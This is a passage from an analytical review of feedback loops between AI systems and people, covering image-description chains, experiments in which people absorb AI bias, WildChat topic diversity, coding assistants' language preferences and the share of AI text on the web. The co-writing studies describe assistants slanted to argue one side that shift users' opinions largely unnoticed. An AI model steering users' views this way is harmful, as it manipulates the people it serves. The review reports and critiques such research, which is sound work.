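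One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. The researchers call the chains' results "visual elevator music". They sorted the final descriptions from all 700 chains into 12 themes, including lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night.

The number 12 is approximate, because it comes from a statistical method for choosing how many groups to divide the descriptions into, and some groups are broad, such as landscapes and animals. When the researchers analysed each randomness setting separately, they mostly found between 15 and 20 groups. Combining the settings can't remove any themes, so the lower total must partly reflect coarser grouping. Sorting the first pictures in the same way would better show how much variety the chains lost.

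Still, the pictures clearly drifted towards familiar scenes. A likely reason is that 50 words leave out most of what a picture shows, so the generator fills the gaps with details that were common in its training images. Chains with very different openings arrived at similar scenes, whereas repeated runs in the Twitch example kept different streamers. This suggests that the models' biases mattered more than chance here. The researchers also tried 16 combinations of other image and description models, with 40 chains each, and again found clusters of similar pictures. The choice of description model affected how much the content changed at each step, while the choice of image generator made almost no difference.

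A similar loop in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) settled even faster. From the second round on, each picture was usually close to the one before it. This shows that single chains stop changing, but not that separate chains reach the same theme. A theme can also change after a chain has settled. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, some of the chains that Hintze's team ran for up to 1,000 rounds suddenly switched to a different generic theme after several hundred.

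No people take part in the chain, so nobody can notice that the prime minister has disappeared from the picture. A user who had asked for that picture would probably reject the red room, repeat the request or add a new idea, and any of these would bring back information that the chain had lost. Hintze and colleagues cite drawing experiments in which people kept more variety when they could respond to one another than when they only passed drawings along. But users can also narrow the results, as in the model by Ferbach and colleagues, where they keep choosing the most popular style.

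## Experiments with people who take AI advice

Experiments show how readily people accept an AI's advice and pass it on as their own judgement. Most examine only this step of the feedback cycle.

### From people to a model and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias from people into a model and then into other people, in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. They published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

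In the main task, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The first 50 participants judged 100 sets each and answered "more sad" 53.1 percent of the time. Most of this bias came from inexperience, since the share was 56.7 percent in the first block of trials and 51.9 percent in the rest.

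The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65.3 percent of them as "more sad", so a bias of 3 percentage points had grown to 15.

Another 50 people then worked with the classifier. They first judged 150 sets on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. When the classifier disagreed, they switched 33 percent of the time. In a separate experiment without a second opinion, people changed their answers only 4 percent of the time.

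The answers participants gave before seeing the classifier's are more informative, because they show what participants had learned from earlier trials. The share of these answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7 percent in the first of six blocks to 61.4 percent in the last. A developer who recorded only these first answers, believing they were independent, would still have collected some of the classifier's bias.

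The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were so noisy, with only 63 percent of them correct. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels and switched 3 percent of them to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, of which 53 percent were "more sad", it classified every set as "more sad". Nothing in the pictures predicted a random label, so the classifier, which always output its top answer, gave the more common label every time, as in the example of the nurses and doctors. The amplification should therefore be much weaker in tasks that people find easy, or with systems that sample their answers.

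### Does it matter that the adviser is an AI?

Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the classifier. Fifty participants saw 100 sets of faces together with the first group's answers, then judged ten sets alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's 53.1 percent. Another 50 people saw this second group's answers and did not become noticeably more biased. Two more groups of 50 received false information about who was advising them.

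| Whose answers participants saw | Whose answers they thought they saw | Rise in "more sad" answers (percentage points) | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's | An AI's | 6.4 | 33% |
| The classifier's | Another person's | 3.9 | 17% |
| Other people's | An AI's | 2.5 | 32% |
| Other people's | Another person's | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

People switched their answers about three times as often when another person's answers were labelled as an AI's. But the classifier also shifted the answers of people who thought it was human, because its answers were more biased and more consistent than those of real participants. People may well pick up biases from one another when those biases are as strong as the classifier's.

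Glickman and Sharot ran the cycle only once. They did not train a second classifier on the last group's answers, which were more biased than the answers used to train the first. They also did not test whether the participants would lose their new bias after the classifier was gone, as the first group had mostly lost its own through practice.

### Accurate advice

The same process can make people more accurate. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. They did 30 trials with each of three simple programs, always giving their own estimate before seeing the program's. One program was always right, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one made large errors in both directions.

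An accurate program reduced participants' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. A biased one shifted their estimates by about 2 points in its direction, a twelfth of its bias. In follow-up experiments, one group of 50 worked with only the accurate program for five blocks, and another group of 50 worked with only the biased one. The accurate program reduced errors by 3.6 points, the biased one shifted estimates by 5 points, and both effects grew from block to block. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the measured influence was equal. Asking users which of their answers an AI had affected would therefore be a poor way to find data free of AI influence.

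An AI's mistakes can also be useful if they offset people's own. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports this benefit in people who learned to estimate the probability that a picture showed a blast cell (an immature blood cell). During part of the training, they saw the AI's prediction after each judgement instead of the correct answer. For example, an overly cautious AI might make overconfident people more careful.

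Glickman and Sharot also tested pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85 percent of the time. Participants looked at six faces at a time, one man and one woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and black), and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.4 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2 percent afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. Participants who saw the generated pictures received no recommendation. If people also absorb biases from pictures they scroll past, then counting only the choices that follow a recommendation would understate AI's influence on the data behind later advice.

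### Writing with a slanted assistant

People can't check advice on matters of opinion against a correct answer. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant affected what participants wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants did not notice the assistant's bias, and that the researchers found the same influence when they repeated the experiment on another topic.

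That study dates from the time of GPT-3, but a larger one from 2026 had a similar result. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which the assistant suggested how to continue a sentence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. They moved less when people only read the suggestions as ordinary text, so part of the influence comes from working the assistant's arguments into one's own essay.

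An essay written with an AI assistant's help can add the assistant's opinion to the data behind later advice. If the writer's attitude has changed too, essays they later write without help may also lean towards the assistant's side.

The researchers chose the slant in both studies, so the results don't show that commercial assistants have one, or how strong it would be. They also don't show that AI advice narrows the range of opinions in a population. If half of a population used an assistant that praised social media and the other half used one that criticized it, opinions might end up further apart. The range would narrow only if most people used assistants that lean the same way.

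### Better stories that resemble each other

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which people wrote short stories, and some of them could get ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains for less creative writers. But these stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using the AI while readers as a group get a narrower range of stories.

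Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) studied the same homogenizing effect on people's ideas. The 2024 studies of stories and ideas used models that are now several generations old, and newer models may produce more or less varied suggestions. The tool's design also matters. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes having the AI take on several personas so that people don't all start from the same suggestions.

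Users can't easily detect this loss of variety. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, some participants said the AI helped them find diverse storylines, while others complained that its content was predictable. Both groups may be right about their own stories. The AI can suggest a plot that is new to one writer but that it has also suggested to a hundred others, and none of them would know without reading each other's stories.

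Adding people to a network of AI systems can also preserve variety that the systems lose on their own. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of participants revised stories. Networks made up only of AI systems lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that opinions ended up less polarized in mixed networks. These results are compatible with Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI ideas reduced variety in human writing, because that finding is relative to people working alone rather than AI systems working alone.

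### After the AI is gone

For a ratchet effect, the shift would have to remain after the advice stops. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants saw simulated tissue samples of dark and light cells. Half of them had to report the disease when most of the cells were dark, and the other half when most were light. A simulated AI labelled most of the samples correctly but was always wrong about those with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones. Unassisted participants misjudged these samples only about 6 percent of the time.

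In an experiment with 199 people, half worked with the AI for 60 samples, and then everyone judged 25 samples alone. Another experiment, with 197 people, had two phases of 40 samples, and each group worked with the AI in only one phase. The table shows how often participants made the AI's mistake on the 40/60 samples.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone (199-person experiment) | 35% | 18% |
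| Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| AI first, then alone (197-person experiment) | 37% | 33% |
| Alone first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, participants kept making the mistake after the AI's advice stopped. It became about half as common in the first experiment and did not fall significantly in the second. People who had already done the task well alone made as many errors as the others once they had the AI. Many followed the AI's advice although they knew it was unreliable. In the 197-person experiment, about 81 percent of participants said they had noticed errors in its recommendations.

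Vicente and Matute write that the advice can influence people in the long term, but their participants went straight from one phase to the next. They offer two explanations for the errors. People may need time to start paying attention again after relying on the AI, in which case the errors would soon disappear. Or they may have learned a wrong rule from the AI, which could last until somebody corrects it. The lack of improvement over 40 samples fits the second explanation better, but a test a week later would be much more informative. Glickman and Sharot also don't establish how long their effect lasts.

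A case study by Kwong and colleagues, cited in Vicente and Matute's later work, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. A group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had unconsciously worked out the model's criteria. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the model caused the change.

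Useful advice can last too. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) follows a counterintuitive strategy for a puzzle through several generations of participants. People in each new generation could choose an earlier participant, watch that person's solutions, and then solve puzzles alone. The study reports that strategies discovered by a machine can spread and survive this way. Lasting influence is therefore a problem only when what people learned is wrong or crowds out equally good alternatives.

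### Warnings and hidden answers

Warnings about the AI reduced its influence in one line of research but not in another. In the 2026 study of writing assistants, warnings before or after the task did not reduce the shift in attitudes. Mor Naaman, who worked on both co-writing studies, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". But in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that a general warning about errors and bias made participants in the tissue task less likely to take over the AI's bias. In another of their experiments, telling people that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80 percent of the time. Warned participants still made more errors than people who had no AI.

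The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Someone who distrusts a label on a tissue sample can check it by looking at the cells again. There is no comparable way to check an argument about the death penalty, and people who distrust it may still find it convincing wherever it came from.

Another option is to delay the advice. In the experiment *Borrowed or kept?*, one group could not see the AI until they had submitted their own position and an outline. A company that did the same could store the outlines separately and train on them as data from before the advice. But outlines from users who had learned from the AI in earlier sessions, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did, would not be independent of it.

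### What a retrained model would learn from these answers

The results on tissue samples suggest that retraining could remove some errors and magnify others. Suppose a hospital pooled the answers from Vicente and Matute's 199-person experiment and used them to train a new model that always gives the most likely answer. On 40/60 samples, 65 percent of the answers people gave with the AI's help were correct, so the new model would learn the correct answer and one round of retraining would remove the bias.

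The result would be different for evenly mixed samples, which had no right answer. Vicente and Matute included five of these in the phase without AI. Participants who had worked with the AI classified 58 percent of them in the direction of its bias, compared with 43 percent for those who had not. A top-answer model trained on the AI-assisted group's answers would classify all of them that way. In this calculation, people filter out mistakes that most of them can see, but even a modest influence on how they classify ambiguous cases can make the model's answers uniform.

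Nobody appears to have published an experiment that retrains an assistant over several rounds on the answers of the people it advised. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) comes closest. It presents a mathematical model in which a company trains each version of its program on answers that people gave with help from the previous version. If people improve on the program's answers, each version is better than the last until people can't improve them further. If people make the answers worse, quality declines from version to version. As with the AI-written X-ray reports, testing the program against the recorded answers can't show whether quality is improving or declining.

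To find out whether people would make the program better or worse, Sühr and colleagues gave 1,408 participants ten packing puzzles each. Each puzzle had 18 items with different weights and values, and participants had three minutes to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Their score was the value they packed as a percentage of the best possible value. People scored 90.9 percent without help, 89.4 percent with suggestions from a program that scored 72 percent on its own, and 92.6 percent with suggestions from one that scored 92 percent.

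Sühr and colleagues estimate from these results that the score would settle at around 92 percent with repeated retraining. If people's scores rise in a straight line with the program's score between the two programs, a 72 percent program would improve to 89 percent after one round of retraining and to 92 percent after two. The low starting score has little effect because people rely mainly on their own skill, and a program that is 20 points worse lowers their score by only about 3 points.

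Sühr and colleagues estimated this loop rather than observing it. They trained their programs on optimal solutions because training them on people's answers would have meant running the experiment in successive rounds. Their estimate also assumes that each new version exactly matches the quality of people's answers. The task made it unusually easy to reject bad advice, since the screen showed the values of the program's suggestion and the participant's own solution side by side. Some people still submitted the worse of the two. The participants who judged faces had no such comparison, which may be why they drifted towards their adviser instead of correcting it.

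The packing scores also measure only quality. Two people can reach the same total value with different items, so the estimate doesn't show whether people's solutions would become more alike as the program improved.

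## Observations of deployed chatbots and coding assistants

Commercial chatbots have millions of users, years of use and a series of new versions, all of which the experiments with people lacked. The companies that run them could follow the whole loop in their own records, but outside researchers usually see only parts of it. Pedreschi and colleagues want studies to follow the recommendations, users' reactions and the retraining through every round. Most available datasets contain only users' choices, not the recommendations that came before them, and outsiders don't know how often a platform retrains.

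Even a complete record would need a comparison group. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an experiment by Huszár and colleagues in which Twitter showed one group of users posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and showed another group a personalized timeline. The personalized timeline amplified political messages, and mainstream right-wing parties gained more from it than left-wing ones. The comparison measures the effect of the recommendations, but it can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of recommending anything.

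A chatbot company could make that separation by training one version of its next model on conversations with its users and another on an equal amount of text from people who had never used the current model. None of the studies in this section included such a comparison, and each covers only some of the steps.

### A year of conversations with GPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for the feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that passed people's messages to OpenAI's models. It holds 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over twelve months. The logs include the users' messages and the model's replies, which are the first two items on Pedreschi's list, but nothing about retraining.

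The researchers tested the idea that users' messages would cover a narrower range of topics over time. They also tested the idea that this narrowing would speed up whenever the website switched to a newer version of GPT, because the newer version would have learned from more recent users.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers had a small language model list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "economic resilience". A clustering program arranged the 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and increasingly broad clusters towards the root. The main analysis used only the concepts the paper calls value-laden, which are the 2.5 percent that another model rated most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

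Their measure, lineage diversity, starts with two concepts drawn at random from users' messages. The researchers find the smallest cluster that contains both, and divide the number of concepts in the whole tree, T, by the number in that cluster. If R is the average of this ratio over all pairs, lineage diversity is

1 − log R / log T.

When the concepts have nothing in common, the smallest shared cluster is the whole tree, so R is 1 and diversity is 1. When every concept is the same, R equals T and diversity is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 0.5 if the smallest shared cluster always holds 1,000 of them.

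Because the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, a few identical pairs can outweigh all the others. Suppose one concept makes up 3.2 percent of all mentions in this tree and the rest have nothing in common. Both draws pick that concept in about one of every 1,000 pairs, and each time the ratio is a million. The average is then about 1,000, which again gives a diversity of about 0.5. If 3 percent of messages were about an election, they could halve the score even if the other 97 percent were as varied as possible.

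The results on the first idea were mixed. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. But the GPT-3.5-turbo trend changed from a fall to a rise when the researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use because many of them began with the same 75 characters. The measure is sensitive to repetition, so its results depend heavily on how well such a filter works.

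Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have changed how they divided tasks between the two models over time, but they doubt that this explains the difference for value-laden concepts.

### Testing for a change of slope

To test the second idea, the researchers used a regression kink design. They fitted one curve to the diversity scores before a switch and another to the scores after it, then checked whether the slopes differed at the switch date. The reasoning is that most other influences, such as a growing user base, change gradually and shouldn't alter the slope on that day.

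The website switched versions four times, twice for each model, but four months of GPT-4 data were missing, so the researchers could test only three switches. On their main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three. Five other measures mostly showed the same change at two of the switches. At the remaining switch, to the last version of GPT-3.5-turbo, only one of the five showed a significant downward change, and one pointed upwards.

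Diversity can still be rising after a downward change of slope. If it had been rising by 0.010 a month and then rose by 0.004 a month, this would count as evidence for the hypothesis under the test. The abstract's claim of "sudden but sustained drops in diversity" is therefore stronger than the test supports.

The mix of users may also have changed. If a website attracts a wave of students in one month, the topics will change even if no individual's interests do. The researchers therefore ran a second analysis on the most active 1 percent of users. It compared each person's conversations before and after the version updates and adjusted for language, the passage of time, the length of conversations and other factors. The estimated effect of an update was negative on all six measures:

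| Measure of diversity | Users in the analysis | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, all concepts | 197 | 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, automated use removed | 272 | 0.35 |
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts | 181 | 0.07 |
| Position of the shared cluster in the tree | 272 | 0.98 |
| Entropy of topics | 227 | 0.035 |
| Difference in topics between conversations | 227 | 0.030 |

Only the last two are significant at the usual 5 percent level, and Qiu and colleagues treat both as secondary because these measures ignore how closely topics are related. A common correction for running six tests would require a p-value below 0.008, and none of the six results meets that threshold. The six negative signs are also weaker evidence than six independent results would be, since all six measures come from the same conversations and tend to move together. The analysis of the main measure covers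 181 people, about one in 900 of the website's users.

### Other explanations for the change

Even if the slope did change at each switch, the feedback loop would be only one possible reason. Qiu and colleagues assume that OpenAI trained each new version on recent users' data. They acknowledge that OpenAI may not have used the WildChat conversations, but argue that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general. That argument works only if OpenAI trained these versions on conversations with ChatGPT users, which the WildChat data can't show.

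A new version also differs from the old one in many ways unrelated to users' conversations. If it declined more questions about religion, people would stop asking them, and the diversity of value-laden concepts would fall. If it became better at programming, it might attract people who rarely discuss politics. In both cases, the change in concepts would result from switching versions, not from earlier advice.

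An abrupt outside event, such as the start of a war or the end of a school term, can also fall in the same week as a switch. Researchers could check for this by running the test on many dates when nothing was updated. If the slope often changed on those dates as well, three changes at three switches would be weak evidence that the switches caused them.

Another problem is that the study measures what people talk about, not what they believe. Two users who take opposite sides on abortion both add the concept "abortion" to the record. If a million people argued about a single election, measured diversity would collapse even if their opinions stayed just as divided. It would not change if people came to agree on every question but kept discussing the same range of topics. The study's mathematical model of lock-in is about beliefs, so the WildChat results don't test it directly.

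The results are compatible with a feedback loop but only weak evidence for one. The GPT-4 trend and the three changes of slope fit the hypothesis, but the GPT-3.5-turbo trend doesn't, and the analysis that best controls for changes in the user base has the least certain result. Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and say they don't know why diversity fell after updates. They propose randomized experiments by AI companies or, for outsiders, a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users. The extension would show how replies affect users, but not how users' reactions affect the next model.

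### Which tools coding assistants prefer

Software looks like a better place to observe the loop, because programmers' choices can be seen in public code. If a programmer accepts an assistant's suggestion of a programming language or a library (a package of ready-made code), the finished program may end up in a public collection that developers use to train the next assistant. The company in the first section, whose assistant recommended the more common of two tools, is a similar case.

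Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the assistants' side of this cycle in *A Study of LLMs’ Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*. They asked eight language models to write the initial code for projects where speed matters and languages such as C, C++ and Rust fit best. Python, which is slower but easier to write, was the most used language in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project (58 percent), and no model used Rust. The models also overused popular libraries. In up to 45 percent of cases, they used NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, although the task didn't require it and the reference solution didn't use it.

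Python's popularity alone may not account for such a strong preference. Twist and colleagues point out that Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, until 2024. A model that gives its most likely answer would turn a modest lead in its training data into a much larger one in its suggestions, as with the photographs of nurses and doctors.

The language test used only five project descriptions, however, and left the choice of language to the model. A programmer who asks for a change to an existing Rust program will normally get Rust back, and a team that has decided on C++ will say so. The model's preference can feed back into the record only when people let the assistant choose, and the study doesn't measure how often they do.

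### Easier with popular languages

People may also choose a popular programming language because the assistant is better at it. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, tested whether assistants are better at popular languages. The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer. They asked five models to solve 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, in each of nine languages, which produced 135,495 programs. LeetCode's automatic judge ran every program once. The table shows the percentage it accepted for three of the models and seven of the languages, with the paper's description of each language's popularity over the previous five years.

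| Language | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Popularity over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.8 | 67.9 | 42.0 | Strong growth |
| Java | 79.4 | 68.7 | 45.5 | Gradual decline |
| C | 67.8 | 58.6 | 38.4 | Gradual decline |
| Go | 76.8 | 50.2 | 39.2 | Rapid growth |
| Rust | 71.2 | 51.8 | 24.1 | Rapid growth |
| Erlang | 24.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Decline |
| Racket | 20.8 | 17.1 | 2.0 | Small but stable |

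Erlang and Racket did far worse than the other languages with all three models in the table. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training data, noting that most of the failed programs in these languages did not compile. That is plausible, but the test may be part of the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two models not shown, failed all 3,011 problems in Erlang, including 765 easy ones. A score of zero could also result from the model formatting its code differently from what LeetCode expects.

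Among widely used languages, the pattern is much weaker. With DeepSeek-V3, Go did better than both C and JavaScript, although both rank above Go in the popularity index the researchers used. Rust was 9 percentage points behind Python with DeepSeek-V3 but 35 points behind with Qwen3-Turbo, so its disadvantage depends heavily on the model.

The paper's summary figures overstate the average gap between the five popular and four less popular languages. For DeepSeek-V3, the paper reports a gap of 44.8 points, but the gap calculated from its published success rates is 28.0. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reported gap is 42.3 points and the calculated gap is 35.6. Leaving Go out of the less popular group reproduces the 42.3 figure, so the researchers may have added Go later without updating the calculation.

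The gap seems to widen on harder problems. With DeepSeek-V3, Rust was 5 points behind Python on easy problems and 12 behind on hard ones. Racket was 47 points behind on easy problems and 55 behind on hard ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers had commercial coding assistants build 17 applications, such as a cinema booking system, with each of six combinations of frameworks, the larger kits that programmers use to build whole applications. The researchers helped only by pasting error messages back into the chat. Established combinations, including one built on the Python framework Django, usually worked within one to three attempts. Svelte with FastAPI and SolidJS with Actix often needed more than five attempts or never worked.

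Current popularity doesn't fully explain these results. FastAPI has slightly more stars on GitHub than Django (about 89,000 to 85,000), a rough sign of how many programmers like a project. But the paper lists over 100,000 questions about Django on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and only about 20,000 about FastAPI. Assistants may therefore favour tools people have written about for many years over tools people like now. That would put new tools at a disadvantage even if no programmer had ever followed an assistant's advice.

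### Has adoption followed?

For the loop to be complete, programmers would have to move towards the languages that assistants handle well, and their new code would have to strengthen the next assistant's bias towards those languages. Gu and colleagues measured success rates rather than adoption. They write that their results are consistent with a Matthew effect, but that AI is not the only influence on programmers' choices and that separating its effect from older advantages remains an open question.

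The popularity trends in the table above don't fit the feedback loop hypothesis well. Python grew, as the hypothesis predicts, but only Go and Rust grew rapidly, although most of the models handled them less well than Python. Java declined even though the assistants wrote it as well as they wrote Python. These trends are only a rough guide, because the five years up to June 2025 began before most programmers had an assistant. Without AI, Go and Rust might have grown faster, or Java might have declined faster. Still, a new or less common language can evidently become more popular while assistants are in wide use.

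Python's rise to first place on GitHub in 2024 is ambiguous for a similar reason. Assistants were spreading at the time, but more people were also building AI systems, usually in Python. Someone who switches to Python to train a neural network adds to the same trend as someone who accepts an assistant's suggestion to use it.

A better test would compare similar libraries released shortly before and shortly after a model's training cutoff. The training data would cover the older library but not the newer one. If assistants influence adoption, the newer library should spread more slowly among programmers who use that model than among those who don't. To find a feedback loop, researchers would then have to check whether code written with the assistant's help made the next model suggest the older library more often.

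### How much of the web is AI text?

Many chatbots share the web as a record, and outsiders can at least sample it. The first section gave estimates that text was AI-generated or AI-edited on 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026 and on 35 percent of new websites in mid-2025. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026.

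The difference is surprising because Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues sampled the same archive, Common Crawl, and both used a detection program called Open Pangram. It is also larger than it first appears. AI text is more common in English, and for English pages Visokay and colleagues estimate a share of 33 percent, or about 28 percent if pages that mix English with another language count too. The two studies agree much better on where AI text is common than on how much there is:

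| Type of address | Bestvater and colleagues (English pages, early 2026) | Visokay and colleagues (all languages, August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The results differ partly because Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages the program flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjust for its errors and add a second detector for pages with English text. The adjustment is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The program flagged only about 1 percent of .com pages from before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms are rare. For missed texts alone to explain the difference in English, the program would have to miss between two-thirds and three-quarters of all AI pages. The studies may also differ in where they draw the line between light AI editing and substantial AI writing. Visokay and colleagues also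 exclude very short pages.

Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release, close to the 35 percent that Dolezal and colleagues found for new websites. If a third of new English pages contain AI text, a third of all English pages could contain it only if almost every page were new or people had rewritten many of the old ones. The higher estimate for all English pages makes more sense if the share among new pages is closer to half. The marketing firm Graphite reports that publishers now put out as many AI-generated articles as human-written ones, which would fit that share.

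Three of these studies rely on some version of the Pangram detector, so an error in it would affect them all. Graphite used a different program for the pages that ChatGPT cites. The AI share of English pages is probably between a tenth and a third, and probably much lower on government and university sites.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then. They also cite a finding by Graphite that the AI share of newly published English articles levelled off from early 2025. Both can be true. If half of all new articles contain AI text every year, the total share keeps rising towards a half as new pages outnumber old ones, just as the company's record drifted towards 80 percent tool A when each new batch contained that proportion.

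AI-written text is spreading more slowly where someone checks the text or an institution's name is on it. According to Visokay and colleagues, an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 found AI use in roughly 9 percent, mostly at small local papers. About four-fifths of the growth across the web came from pages on the least connected sites.

### Habits that spread and habits that stop

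AI text has changed the style of writing on the web. Bestvater and colleagues counted several habits typical of chatbots in pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes became about twice as common, and contrasts of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as common. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites with AI text also had a more positive tone, scoring 0.70 for positive sentiment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for other websites.

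Words that chatbots are known for, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled in frequency during 2023, from 11.9 to 25.7 per 10,000 words. Two years later the figure was almost the same, 26.0, although the share of .com pages with signs of AI had risen from 3.8 to 9.4 percent. If each new model simply absorbed the habits of earlier ones from the web, these words should have kept spreading as AI text did. Developers may have trained newer models to avoid them, or people may have edited them out because they had become a known sign of AI writing. Either would be a balancing loop, in which a habit becomes so common that people start to correct it.

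Someone has to notice a habit before it can be corrected this way, and a strange word is easier to notice than the same three product recommendations repeated across a thousand articles.

Text from different companies' chatbots can add to the same loop. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study, reports that different language models give similar answers. If so, training a model on a rival's output has much the same effect as training it on its own, and mixing several companies' text offers little protection against the loop. The similarity is a starting condition for the loop but doesn't prove that the loop is occurring, since shared training sources could also make the answers similar.

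### From conversations to training data

Visokay and colleagues note that the effect of AI text on the web on later models depends on how much weight developers give it in training. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text to affect the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. They think the later stages, which shape how the model behaves towards users, will probably be unaffected, because developers mostly use newly produced data there.

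However, user feedback also enters the later stages. OpenAI used ratings from users for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and Cursor trains on users' reactions to code suggestions. The two companies' statements are better evidence of a closed loop than the WildChat data because both companies say they trained models on users' reactions. OpenAI released its update more than a year after the last model version in WildChat, so its statement doesn't fill the gap in that study.

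The practices the two companies describe also differ from training on whole conversations. A rating or an accepted suggestion shows the developer which of the model's own answers people liked, so its effect resembles that of users publishing only their favourite pictures. A conversation also contains the user's own words, including facts and objections that the model didn't supply. Training on conversations could therefore bring in independent information along with repeated advice, and the balance would depend on how much users add and how much they repeat.
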